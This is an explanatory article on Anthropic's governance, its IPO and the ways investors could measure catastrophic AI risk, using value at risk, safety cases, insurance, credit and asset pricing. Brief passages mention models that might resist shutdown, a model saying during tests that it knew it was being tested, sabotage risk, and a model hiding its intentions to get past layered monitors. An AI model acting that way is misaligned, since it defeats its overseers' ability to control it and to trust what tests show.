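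The founders' unanimity rule partly addresses this concern, since one of them could refuse to join such an alliance. But NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion article, predicts that the seven will keep agreeing with Amodei because they have shared the same beliefs for years. Former employees had told its writer that the company's view on existential risk was hard to contradict. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which weakens the motive of personal gain, though they may still want more money to give to good causes.

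The other worry is about who the trustees are. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, was one of its first trustees, but he left in 2024 for a US government post. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise it wants from trustees. It could fairly add that trustees choose directors and don't have to judge models themselves, but they would still need to recognise a director who could, and to know when one was being too easily reassured.

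In 2023, when Anthropic was creating the Trust, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders as ceding control of the board to outside experts with little to gain from the company's success. The founders have since kept more control than that description suggests. In its filing, Anthropic explains this by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also says it has turned down profitable work, such as image and video generation, to save computing power for research and safety. That is a commercial sacrifice, but the founders favoured it, so it doesn't show whether the Trust could impose one they opposed.

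The best example of restraint so far is Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and in June it released a related model, Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the Trust and the founders agreed on the delay when they "felt they were leading the pack".

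### The changed pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could no longer keep its models safe. It removed that promise in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) describes the replacement as a set of published goals on which the company grades itself. The new policy still mentions delay, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to an Axios passage reproduced in armageddonprose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*.

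Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches accepts his reasoning and finds it alarming because it is sound. Fried and Reiter similarly concluded that if only one or two developers have guardians, other companies will take up whatever those developers turn down.

Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. Tech Trenches notes the timing without claiming that investors asked for the change. Outside shareholders had little formal power over Anthropic then, and the company's policy required its board to consult the Trust before changing the policy. So limited investor control did not stop Anthropic from dropping the promise, and competition seems to have been enough to make it do so.

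That same week, the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract with Anthropic and blacklist the company unless it dropped its restrictions on military use of its models (Eadicicco and Goldman, 2026, *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*). Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal court found in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic was willing to lose business over how customers used its models, though it had just given itself more room to keep up with rivals in building them.

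Amodei listed the Pentagon dispute, the Mythos delay and Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China among the costs the company had accepted. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms included the dropped pledge. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

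When Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message published by Hindustan Times. His promise made no exception for a company that has fallen behind its rivals, but the February policy does. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Shareholders who accepted weak rights for the sake of safety are relying on the promise rather than the policy. If Amodei broke that promise, only the directors the Trust elects would have the votes to overrule him.

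## Whether the risk can be measured well enough to act on

Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary leaves open how anyone would know when a model was safe enough. Investors have the same difficulty, though they don't all need the same precision. A buyer who wants a discount for the chance of disaster needs at least a rough probability, but a shareholder who asks whether Anthropic could afford to pause can learn much of the answer from its accounts.

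### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described the danger to investors in words, warning that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them, turned them into weapons or let them run with high autonomy, the Associated Press reported. CBS News quoted passages about models that might "resist shutdown" and models that help build their successors and pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will spot every capability it should restrict.

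None of these accounts gives a probability or dollar figure for catastrophic harm. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Its commercial risks, by contrast, came with figures. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*), and many customers can cut their spending at any time.

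In the United States, the SEC requires a company to describe its material risks but not to estimate how likely they are. The law that protects companies' forecasts from many shareholder lawsuits doesn't cover IPOs, so shareholders could use a published estimate that turned out too low as evidence against the company. Investors also can't learn much from the length of the warnings. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

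### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and funds usually start measuring risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a holding should exceed only a stated share of the time. Suppose a fund has 100 months of records for a $100 million portfolio. In 95 of those months it made money or lost no more than $10 million. In the other five it lost $12 million, $14 million, $15 million, $19 million and $40 million. Its monthly VaR at the 95% level is $10 million.

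Expected shortfall is the average loss in the months beyond the value-at-risk (VaR) threshold, which is $20 million in this example. If the worst month had lost $90 million instead of $40 million, VaR would not have changed, but expected shortfall would have risen to $30 million. That is why international bank regulators replaced VaR with expected shortfall in their market-risk rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

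Both measures need a long record from conditions similar to those ahead. By December 4, Anthropic's shares had traded on only 11 days, while a daily VaR at the 99% level estimates a loss that should be exceeded on about one day in 100. Analysts can use the records of chipmakers and software companies instead, but those don't include anything like an AI catastrophe either. Records from calm years mislead even in familiar markets. In August 2007, David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would not be expected in the life of the universe.

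An analyst could add the chance of a catastrophe by hand. Suppose a $100 share has a 5% chance of halving over the next year and a 0.5% chance of becoming worthless. Its one-year VaR at the 99% level is $50, the same as it would be with no chance of ruin, because VaR ignores the worst 1% of cases. Expected shortfall at the same level averages the losses in that 1%. Half of them are total losses and the other half are $50, so it is $75. If the analyst had guessed a 0.1% chance of ruin, it would be $55. Expected shortfall does reflect the catastrophe, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's guess.

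### Expert probabilities

Some insiders have guessed at the odds. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A year later an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

An investor can't put Amodei's figure straight into a valuation. He gave no date for it, and a 25% chance spread evenly is about 1.4% a year over 20 years but about 5.6% a year over five. He also meant the figure to include events that destabilise society or involve severe misuse, and a developer's shares might do well in some of those.

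Groups of experts give different answers too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions, argued about the risk of human extinction. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 was 3%, the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

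Researchers' estimates also change with the wording of the question, so they do not reflect a stable belief. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. When asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, respondents gave a median of 10%, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen.

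Forecasters earn trust by being right repeatedly, but nobody can check their estimates this way for an event that happens at most once. Expert estimates can still set the low and high ends of a range of probabilities. If a fund would make the same decision at 0.4% and at 10%, it doesn't need a more precise estimate within that range.

### Model evaluations

Evaluators can test a model by setting it tasks related to a feared harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning a toxin's production, and recording how often it succeeds. This is a firmer basis for judging risk than opinion. Evaluators need access to the model before release, tasks that resemble the real danger, and enough time and skill to draw out the model's full ability. Their results are mostly a lower bound on that ability, since a model may fail a task only because they prompted it badly.

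Harmless results are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. If a model does nothing dangerous in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of dangerous responses is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to 100,000 dangerous responses a day from a model that people use 100 million times a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

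Nobody has found a reliable way to convert a test score into a yearly chance of disaster. For example, the added danger from a model that can find software flaws depends on who has it, how good the defences are and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic told investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to the Associated Press.

Evaluations give investors better information about sales. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) described Anthropic's release of one underlying model in two versions on November 9. Fable 5.2 is for general use, and Mythos 5.2 is only for organisations that pass checks for cybersecurity or biomedical work. A strong result on a dangerous task can therefore shrink a product's market months before any accident.

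### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 killed 167 people. Operators must explain how their platform could fail and why their precautions are enough, and the regulator judges the argument.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts arguments that an AI model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that AI advisers with a proven record judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. In 2025 Anthropic published something close to a safety case, arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus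 4 was very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed it and broadly agreed.

A safety case appeals to investors because it states its assumptions openly, so outsiders can challenge them one at a time. Suppose a developer relies on testing, automatic monitoring and human review, and thinks each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous plan. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 1,000. If one cause can defeat all three, such as a model that hides its intentions well, the chance could be close to one in ten. Most of the dispute is about how likely the safeguards are to fail together, and there is little evidence on this.

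A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, shortly after its makers and the air force had produced a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

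### Independent audits

An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules and broad access to records, and they are legally liable for careless work. AI auditors have no agreed standard for what counts as safe, so although they can establish whether a developer ran the tests it reported and followed its own release policy, they can't yet certify that the policy was strict enough.

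thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and see its models and decisions as they happen. An embedded evaluator could notice that managers had overruled their safety staff, which a test of the finished model would never reveal. Investors would benefit only if the evaluator could publish such a finding without the company's permission.

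How evaluators are paid matters as much as what access they have. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for its other Enron work, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. An evaluator who depends on one developer for income or access would face similar pressure. A shareholder can ask who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and who reads their reports, and can verify the answers without technical knowledge.

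### Insurers

Insurers have to decide whether a risk can be measured well enough, because they must either quote a price or decline the business. A premium covers the expected claims, the insurer's costs and a margin for error. Insurers can usually estimate the expected claims because they have thousands of customers whose accidents are mostly unrelated.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 companies a policy against AI errors, and each company has a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the total will hardly ever exceed $130 million. But if all 10,000 companies use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The expected claims are the same in both cases, but only the first is a normal insurance business. The insurance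 broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not thousands of losses at once, according to AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure*.

AllMind noted that in 2025 Great American, Chubb and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. AIG filed similar exclusions but told the Financial Times it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions, The Information found. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cited that figure in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens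 to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It argued that insurers have become the main regulators of AI use in America, but that they regulate by withdrawing coverage.

Insurers still sell cover for AI failures that can be measured. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold policies that pay when an AI system performs below a promised level. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing a similar product from the start-up Armilla. It pays if, for example, a chatbot becomes much less accurate than it was in initial tests.

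AI developers can buy far less insurance than they might need. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount. Anthropic told investors that the market for AI cover is "nascent and evolving" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the National Law Review reported.

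Insurers learned to price cyber risk after heavy losses in the 2010s, as Semafor noted, but nuclear power may be the closer comparison for the largest losses. Insurers never had a good estimate of the odds of a meltdown, so they limited what they would pay. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and the industry shares further losses up to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides who pays.

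Insurers' withdrawal from AI also removes a possible check on developers. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, compares this check to fire insurance. A homeowner gains little from protecting the neighbours' houses, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains a lot, so it will pay attention to fire safety. An insurer with enough money at stake in frontier AI could similarly demand tests and charge careless developers more. With $300 million at stake, it has little reason to hire people who could assess a model.

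### Rating agencies and lenders

Credit ratings give a rough indication of how likely a developer is to default. About one in ten companies rated in the BB band, which includes Anthropic's BB+, has historically defaulted within ten years. That record comes from airlines, retailers and manufacturers, and it measures ordinary failure to pay. Agencies have no record of a company losing its main product overnight because of an accident at a competitor.

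Lenders put a number on default risk when they set an interest rate. Anthropic's junior debt yields around 8.5%. If safe government bonds paid 4%, the extra 4.5 points would have to cover expected losses. Assuming that junior lenders would recover 30% of their money after a default, they would break even at a default rate of 4.5 / 0.7, or about 6.4% a year. Their actual estimate is probably much lower, since part of the extra interest compensates them for uncertainty. The yield also combines every cause of default, so the risk of catastrophe can't be separated out.

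Lenders to data centres and chip-leasing companies avoid some of this by getting guarantees. In a $63 billion deal announced on October 26, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, summarising a Fortune report, states that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom would cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $21.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion.

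With that guarantee, the lenders need to know less about Anthropic and more about Broadcom and the resale market. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA warned that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to other customers than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. In an earlier arrangement, a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

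A serious AI accident could make all of these protections fail together. Anthropic might stop paying just as demand for used AI chips collapsed and Broadcom lost orders from its other customers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that suppliers' guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. Before 2008, the insurer AIG similarly guaranteed mortgage investments for many banks, and it needed a government rescue when those investments all lost value at once.

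Some data-centre companies are at risk even without an accident because they depend on steady growth. They borrow to build before their customers' demand is certain, and The Information pointed out that this could endanger them and their lenders if supply overtakes demand. Oracle and CoreWeave have both bet heavily on OpenAI, and their shares fell after a news story described new problems there, on top of missed targets and lagging growth.

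### What a delay would do to Anthropic

The six state officials asked Anthropic how delays of 6, 12 and 24 months would affect it. An outsider can roughly estimate the effects from published figures.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The November sales raised $117.6 billion, or about $116.5 billion after fees. Together these come to about $248 billion. This total excludes unused bank credit, which is roughly $15 billion judging by the liquidity figure in UA.News, because a bank may not lend freely to a company in trouble.

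On November 10, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer. The total was up slightly from $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing. Anthropic can't cancel or avoid paying most of these commitments. Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion listed in a September draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported. The main exception is the SpaceX contracts, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

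The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. Sales start at $81 billion a year, Anthropic's annualised rate at the end of October.
2. Payments for computing are $70.7 billion in the first year and $103 billion in the second. The second figure is an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) of what the five largest contracts will cost each year once the suppliers deliver everything.
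3. Partners' fees and marketing take 19% of sales, as they did in the first half of 2026.
4. All other costs, mainly staff, come to $1.5 billion a month, which is about what the third-quarter results imply.
5. Anthropic raises no new money, and the delay starts at once.

The table shows how much of the $248 billion would remain, in billions of dollars. The top row shows the amount with no delay, for comparison.

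| Sales | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, and sales grow 5% a month | 241 | 246 | 282 |
| Delay, and sales stay level | 236 | 225 | 170 |
| Delay, and sales fall 5% a month | 233 | 210 | 116 |
| Delay, and sales fall 10% a month | 229 | 199 | 89 |
| Delay, and sales stop altogether | 204 | 159 | 38 |

Anthropic could afford to go six months without a new model in all of these cases, even with no customers. If it said it could not pause for that long, the reason would be its rivals, its share price or its staff's wealth, not a shortage of cash. A year also looks affordable, though Anthropic would lose about 70% of its revenue by the end of it if sales fell 10% a month.

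Two years would be far more serious. Anthropic bought its computing expecting growth, and on these assumptions it needs sales of about $149 billion a year to cover its second-year costs. If sales stayed level, it would use up about a third of its cash, and if they fell 5% a month, more than half. It would still have around $727 billion of commitments ahead. Ending the SpaceX contracts would save up to $37 billion in the second year, but the estimate of $103 billion also leaves out several smaller contracts that might add $12 billion or more.

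Nobody knows how fast customers would leave during a freeze on new models. Observer noted that usage-based sales made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so customers could leave quickly. The little evidence available suggests they might not. thezvi thinks Anthropic's models slipped against its rivals' in the third quarter, yet its revenue still grew by 47%. But Anthropic was releasing new models throughout, and a freeze would give customers much more reason to leave.

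Delaying new models could raise Anthropic's sales for a while. The company used at most 27% of its computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic says demand exceeds the computing it has. If it paused both training and releases, it could sell some of the freed capacity. It would have less to sell if it kept training and only withheld the new models.

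Lenders and suppliers would probably react before the cash ran short. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can pay some of its lease costs by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, UA.News reported. A delay that slowed sales could trigger those terms and leave existing shareholders with a smaller stake.

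No outsider could make this table for OpenAI, which has not published comparable accounts.

### Why a stress test can work without a probability

The delay table is a stress test. It shows what a specified event would do to a company's finances without estimating how likely the event is. An investor needs that probability to value a share, but not to find out whether the company could survive the event.

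Insurers already use this method for terrorism, where past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Lloyd's has required its underwriters to calculate what they would owe if a two-tonne bomb exploded in central Manhattan. An underwriter who would owe too much can insure fewer buildings in the area, whether the chance of a bomb is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

Analysts can also run the test backwards by asking what it would take to ruin the company and whether that is believable. A two-year delay alone would not exhaust Anthropic's cash in any of the cases above. With an added accident bill of $65 billion, as large as BP's after Deepwater Horizon, the company would still have about $51 billion if sales fell 5% a month, but would be about $27 billion short if sales stopped altogether. Running out of money within two years therefore takes something like a government ban combined with a very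 large liability. It is easier to argue sensibly about whether one accident could cause both than about the difference between 0.4% and 10%.

A stress test covers only the events its designers thought of, and usually only their direct effects. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and by November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks. An investor should therefore trust a failing grade more than a passing one. A company that can't survive a mild scenario has a problem however likely that scenario is, but a company may pass only because the test left out the events that threaten it.

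Funds can run the same kind of test on their own holdings. For example, a fund might have 0.3% of its money in Anthropic and 14% in the five largest American technology companies. If a serious accident led governments to suspend new frontier models, and Anthropic fell by 80% and the five large companies by 30%, the fund would lose about 4.4% of its value. Anthropic would account for only about a twentieth of that loss.

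## Whether market prices take account of catastrophic risk

A fund can use a stress test to estimate how much it would lose in a disaster, but somebody still has to judge how likely the disaster is. Some investors think the market price already reflects that judgment. They reason that thousands of well-informed people trade these shares, so a fund that pays the market price should be fairly rewarded for the risk. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary dangers such as losing customers, but much weaker for catastrophes, because buyers allow only for what they themselves expect to gain or lose.

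### How investors price different futures

An extra dollar is worth more to people in bad years, when they have less to spend. Economists therefore price an asset by going through the possible futures one at a time. They multiply what the asset would pay in each future by the chance of that future, and by how much an extra dollar would be worth to investors then. The price is the sum:

P = Σ p(s) · m(s) · X(s)

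The chance of future s is p(s), the payout is X(s), and m(s) is the value of a dollar in that future compared with a dollar today.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that next year is ordinary, a 4% chance that an AI accident damages the economy, and a 1% chance that everyone dies. If the year is ordinary, a dollar then is worth 95 cents today. If there is an accident, it is worth $2 because so many people are poorer. If everyone dies, it is worth nothing.

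If an accident has a 4% chance of happening, and people value an extra dollar twice as much after it, a contract that pays $100 only after the accident would cost 0.04 × 2 × $100 = $8, twice its average payout. A contract that pays $100 only after extinction is worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because nobody could collect.

In this example, a developer's share will be worth $110 after an ordinary year and $20 after an accident, and a supermarket's share will be worth $104 and $95 respectively. The table shows how their prices change if one disaster becomes a percentage point more likely and an ordinary year a point less likely.

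| | Price today | Accident more likely | Extinction more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100.88 | −0.6% | −1.0% |
| Supermarket | $101.46 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Investors who became more worried about an accident would move money from an AI developer to a supermarket, but greater worry about extinction would give them no reason to prefer either company.

### Why extinction hardly affects the choice of shares

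Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction in the next decade above 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly chance, or hazard, of about 1.05%, because 0.9895 to the power of ten is about 0.90.

If a share's payout grows steadily, its price is roughly the yearly payout divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. When that difference is 4%, the share is worth 25 times its payout. The hazard of 1.05% a year adds to the discount rate, so the multiple falls to 1 / (0.04 + 0.0105), or about 20, and the share loses about a fifth of its value.

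Every share with the same discount rate and growth loses the same fifth of its value, whether the company trains AI models or supplies water. Investors gain nothing by swapping one such share for another, so relative prices and the proportion of capital that goes to AI developers need not change.

Fast-growing companies would lose more, because more of their value lies in distant years. A share priced at 50 times its annual payout would fall by about a third, to 33 times. But people who fear AI often expect it to bring much faster growth if nothing goes wrong. Raising their forecast of a developer's yearly growth by 1.05 percentage points would cancel the hazard's effect on the price.

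Even the fall of a fifth in share prices depends on interest rates rising. Investors compare shares with safe bonds, and extinction would make both worthless, so the risk alone doesn't make shares less attractive than bonds. Share prices fall only if people respond to the danger by saving less and spending more, which pushes up the return savers demand on all assets, including bonds.

American share prices may not have fully reflected the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even, yet prices fell by only a few percent. Many investors surely thought war less likely than he did, but those who agreed with him had little to gain by selling shares for dollars that a nuclear war would also have made worthless.

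An investor who expects extinction can still profit by betting against long-term bonds if other investors start to fear extinction before it happens. If buyers began to allow for a 1.05% annual risk of extinction, an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 27% of its price. But she would have to pay to maintain the bet until other investors became afraid, which she might never see happen. Few people have a strong reason to trade on such a belief, so prices may not reflect it even if many investors hold it.

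### Disasters that people survive

A survivable disaster can change relative prices, but only by its expected cost to shareholders. The developer in the earlier example is worth $1.5 trillion and could cause $10 trillion of damage. If the chance of that happening this year is 1%, the expected damage is $100 billion. If the courts made the company pay $65 billion, the size of BP's bill for Deepwater Horizon, the expected cost to shareholders would be $650 million, or about 0.04% of the company's value. If claimants took the whole company, the expected cost would be $15 billion, or 1%. Other people would bear the rest of the damage, and buyers have no reason to subtract those people's losses from the price they offer for shares.

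Stricter liability would make a company's share price reflect more of the damage it might cause, up to the value of the company. Expected regulation has a similar effect. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis studied American utilities after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and found that those with nuclear plants lost more of their market value than those without. Investors could tell the companies apart because only the owners of nuclear plants faced new costs.

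Frontier developers are harder to sort in this way. After an accident at OpenAI, some customers might move to Anthropic and raise its value, while new rules for all developers might lower it. If Anthropic's price stayed the same, investors might be ignoring the danger, or the two effects might have cancelled each other out.

### Three theories of disaster

Robert Barro, an economist at Harvard, used past catastrophes to explain why investors demand much higher returns from shares than from safe bonds. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), he counted 60 episodes in 35 countries in which output per person fell by at least 15%, mostly during the world wars and the Great Depression. The chance of such a fall was about 1.7% per country per year, and the average fall was about 29%.

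Barro assumed that people strongly dislike risk. With a risk aversion of 4, a 29% fall in everyone's spending makes an extra dollar worth about four times as much. Investors will therefore accept a much lower interest rate on safe bonds that keep paying in such times. In a simplified version of his model, a 1.7% yearly chance of disaster lowers that rate by about five percentage points. A 1.7% yearly chance of extinction would instead raise it by 1.7 points, because nobody would be left to receive the payments. Analysts therefore can't infer how worried investors are from interest rates without some idea of which kind of catastrophe investors fear.

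Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh argued in 2012 that disasters have been far too rare to explain the high return on shares.

Martin Weitzman, also at Harvard, showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that when losses have no known limit, the value of securing one extra dollar for the future can be infinite if the probability of larger losses falls too slowly. Suppose each further halving of people's incomes is half as likely as the one before but makes a dollar four times as valuable. Each halving then adds twice as much to the total value as the one before, so the total is infinite. If each halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, it would add 0.4 times as much, and the total would be finite.

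William Nordhaus of Yale replied that the infinite result needs several unusual conditions at once. Extreme losses must remain quite likely, people must be very averse to them, and society must be unable to learn and change course in time. Robert Pindyck of MIT pointed out that the infinity disappears if there is any limit on how much an extra dollar can be worth. Weitzman used such a limit, based on how much people pay to reduce their risk of death. People who expect AI to get out of control quickly would dispute only Nordhaus's point about learning, since they think there may be no second chance.

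In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asked how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In one example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption a year (1% × 6), which is less than the gain. As people get richer, they value staying alive more compared with buying more things, and the equivalent loss eventually reaches 10%, equal to the gain.

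If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, they should carry on for 40 years. They would accept a total extinction risk of about one in three, and survivors would consume 55 times as much as at the start. If their risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compared similar scenarios and also found the results "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion, though it concluded that, even under more conservative assumptions, society spends far too little on making AI safe.

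Jones's calculation includes the value of people's lives, whereas share prices reflect only payments to shareholders, so a developer could have a high stock market value while taking risks that would fail his test.

### AI shares as insurance

Fear of AI could also make AI shares more expensive. People who worry that AI will take their jobs while making its owners rich might buy shares in AI companies as insurance, because the shares would pay off when they needed money.

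Chen (2026) models this idea in *Hedging the Singularity*. In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises the whole economy's consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share of it, so they consume 25% less. AI companies' portion of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Households can buy listed AI shares but not the private stakes that gain most. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

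| Yearly chance of the advance | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance of the advance in AI makes AI shares twice as expensive as other shares. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance that AI shares provide. A high price for an AI developer therefore doesn't show that buyers expect things to go well.

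Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the paper presenting the model, except for the preface and most of one appendix, and he says they made minor mathematical errors. The model's evidence from real markets is also thin. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but some of that came from faster earnings growth. The basic pricing formula is standard, though, and the figures for other shares follow directly from it.

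Chen's argument also suggests that most of the extra price of AI shares should disappear once developers go public and households can buy stakes in them. Other AI shares did fall in the days after Anthropic listed, but investors had plenty of commercial reasons to sell.

### What interest rates can show

If extinction and rapid growth both make people less willing to save, economists could look for signs of either belief in long-term interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard rule for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

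r = ρ + g / σ

If people's impatience (ρ) is 1%, their willingness to move spending from one year to another (σ) is 1, and their consumption grows (g) by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. The chance of extinction adds to impatience, so Hubinger's 10% over a decade would raise the rate from 2% to about 3%.

Share prices are a poorer guide because growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If σ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, is 1, the two effects cancel. If σ is 0.5, an extra point of growth adds two points to the discount rate, and a share priced at 25 times its payout falls to 20 times. Faster growth then lowers the price as much as the extinction hazard does, even though investors expect to get richer.

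Chow and colleagues tested the rule using inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields give the real rate directly, with data from countries including Britain since 1985 and the United States since 1999. They also used professional forecasters' ten-year predictions of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and adjusted for the risk of government default. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth, and growth tended to be faster in the ten years after rates were high.

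They admit that their observations of real rates and later growth are not independent of one another. The American data cover just over two decades, so they contain only two separate ten-year periods. Growth expectations did not reach 30% in any country in the sample. Their test covers only growth, and for extinction they rely on other research into how the risk of dying affects saving.

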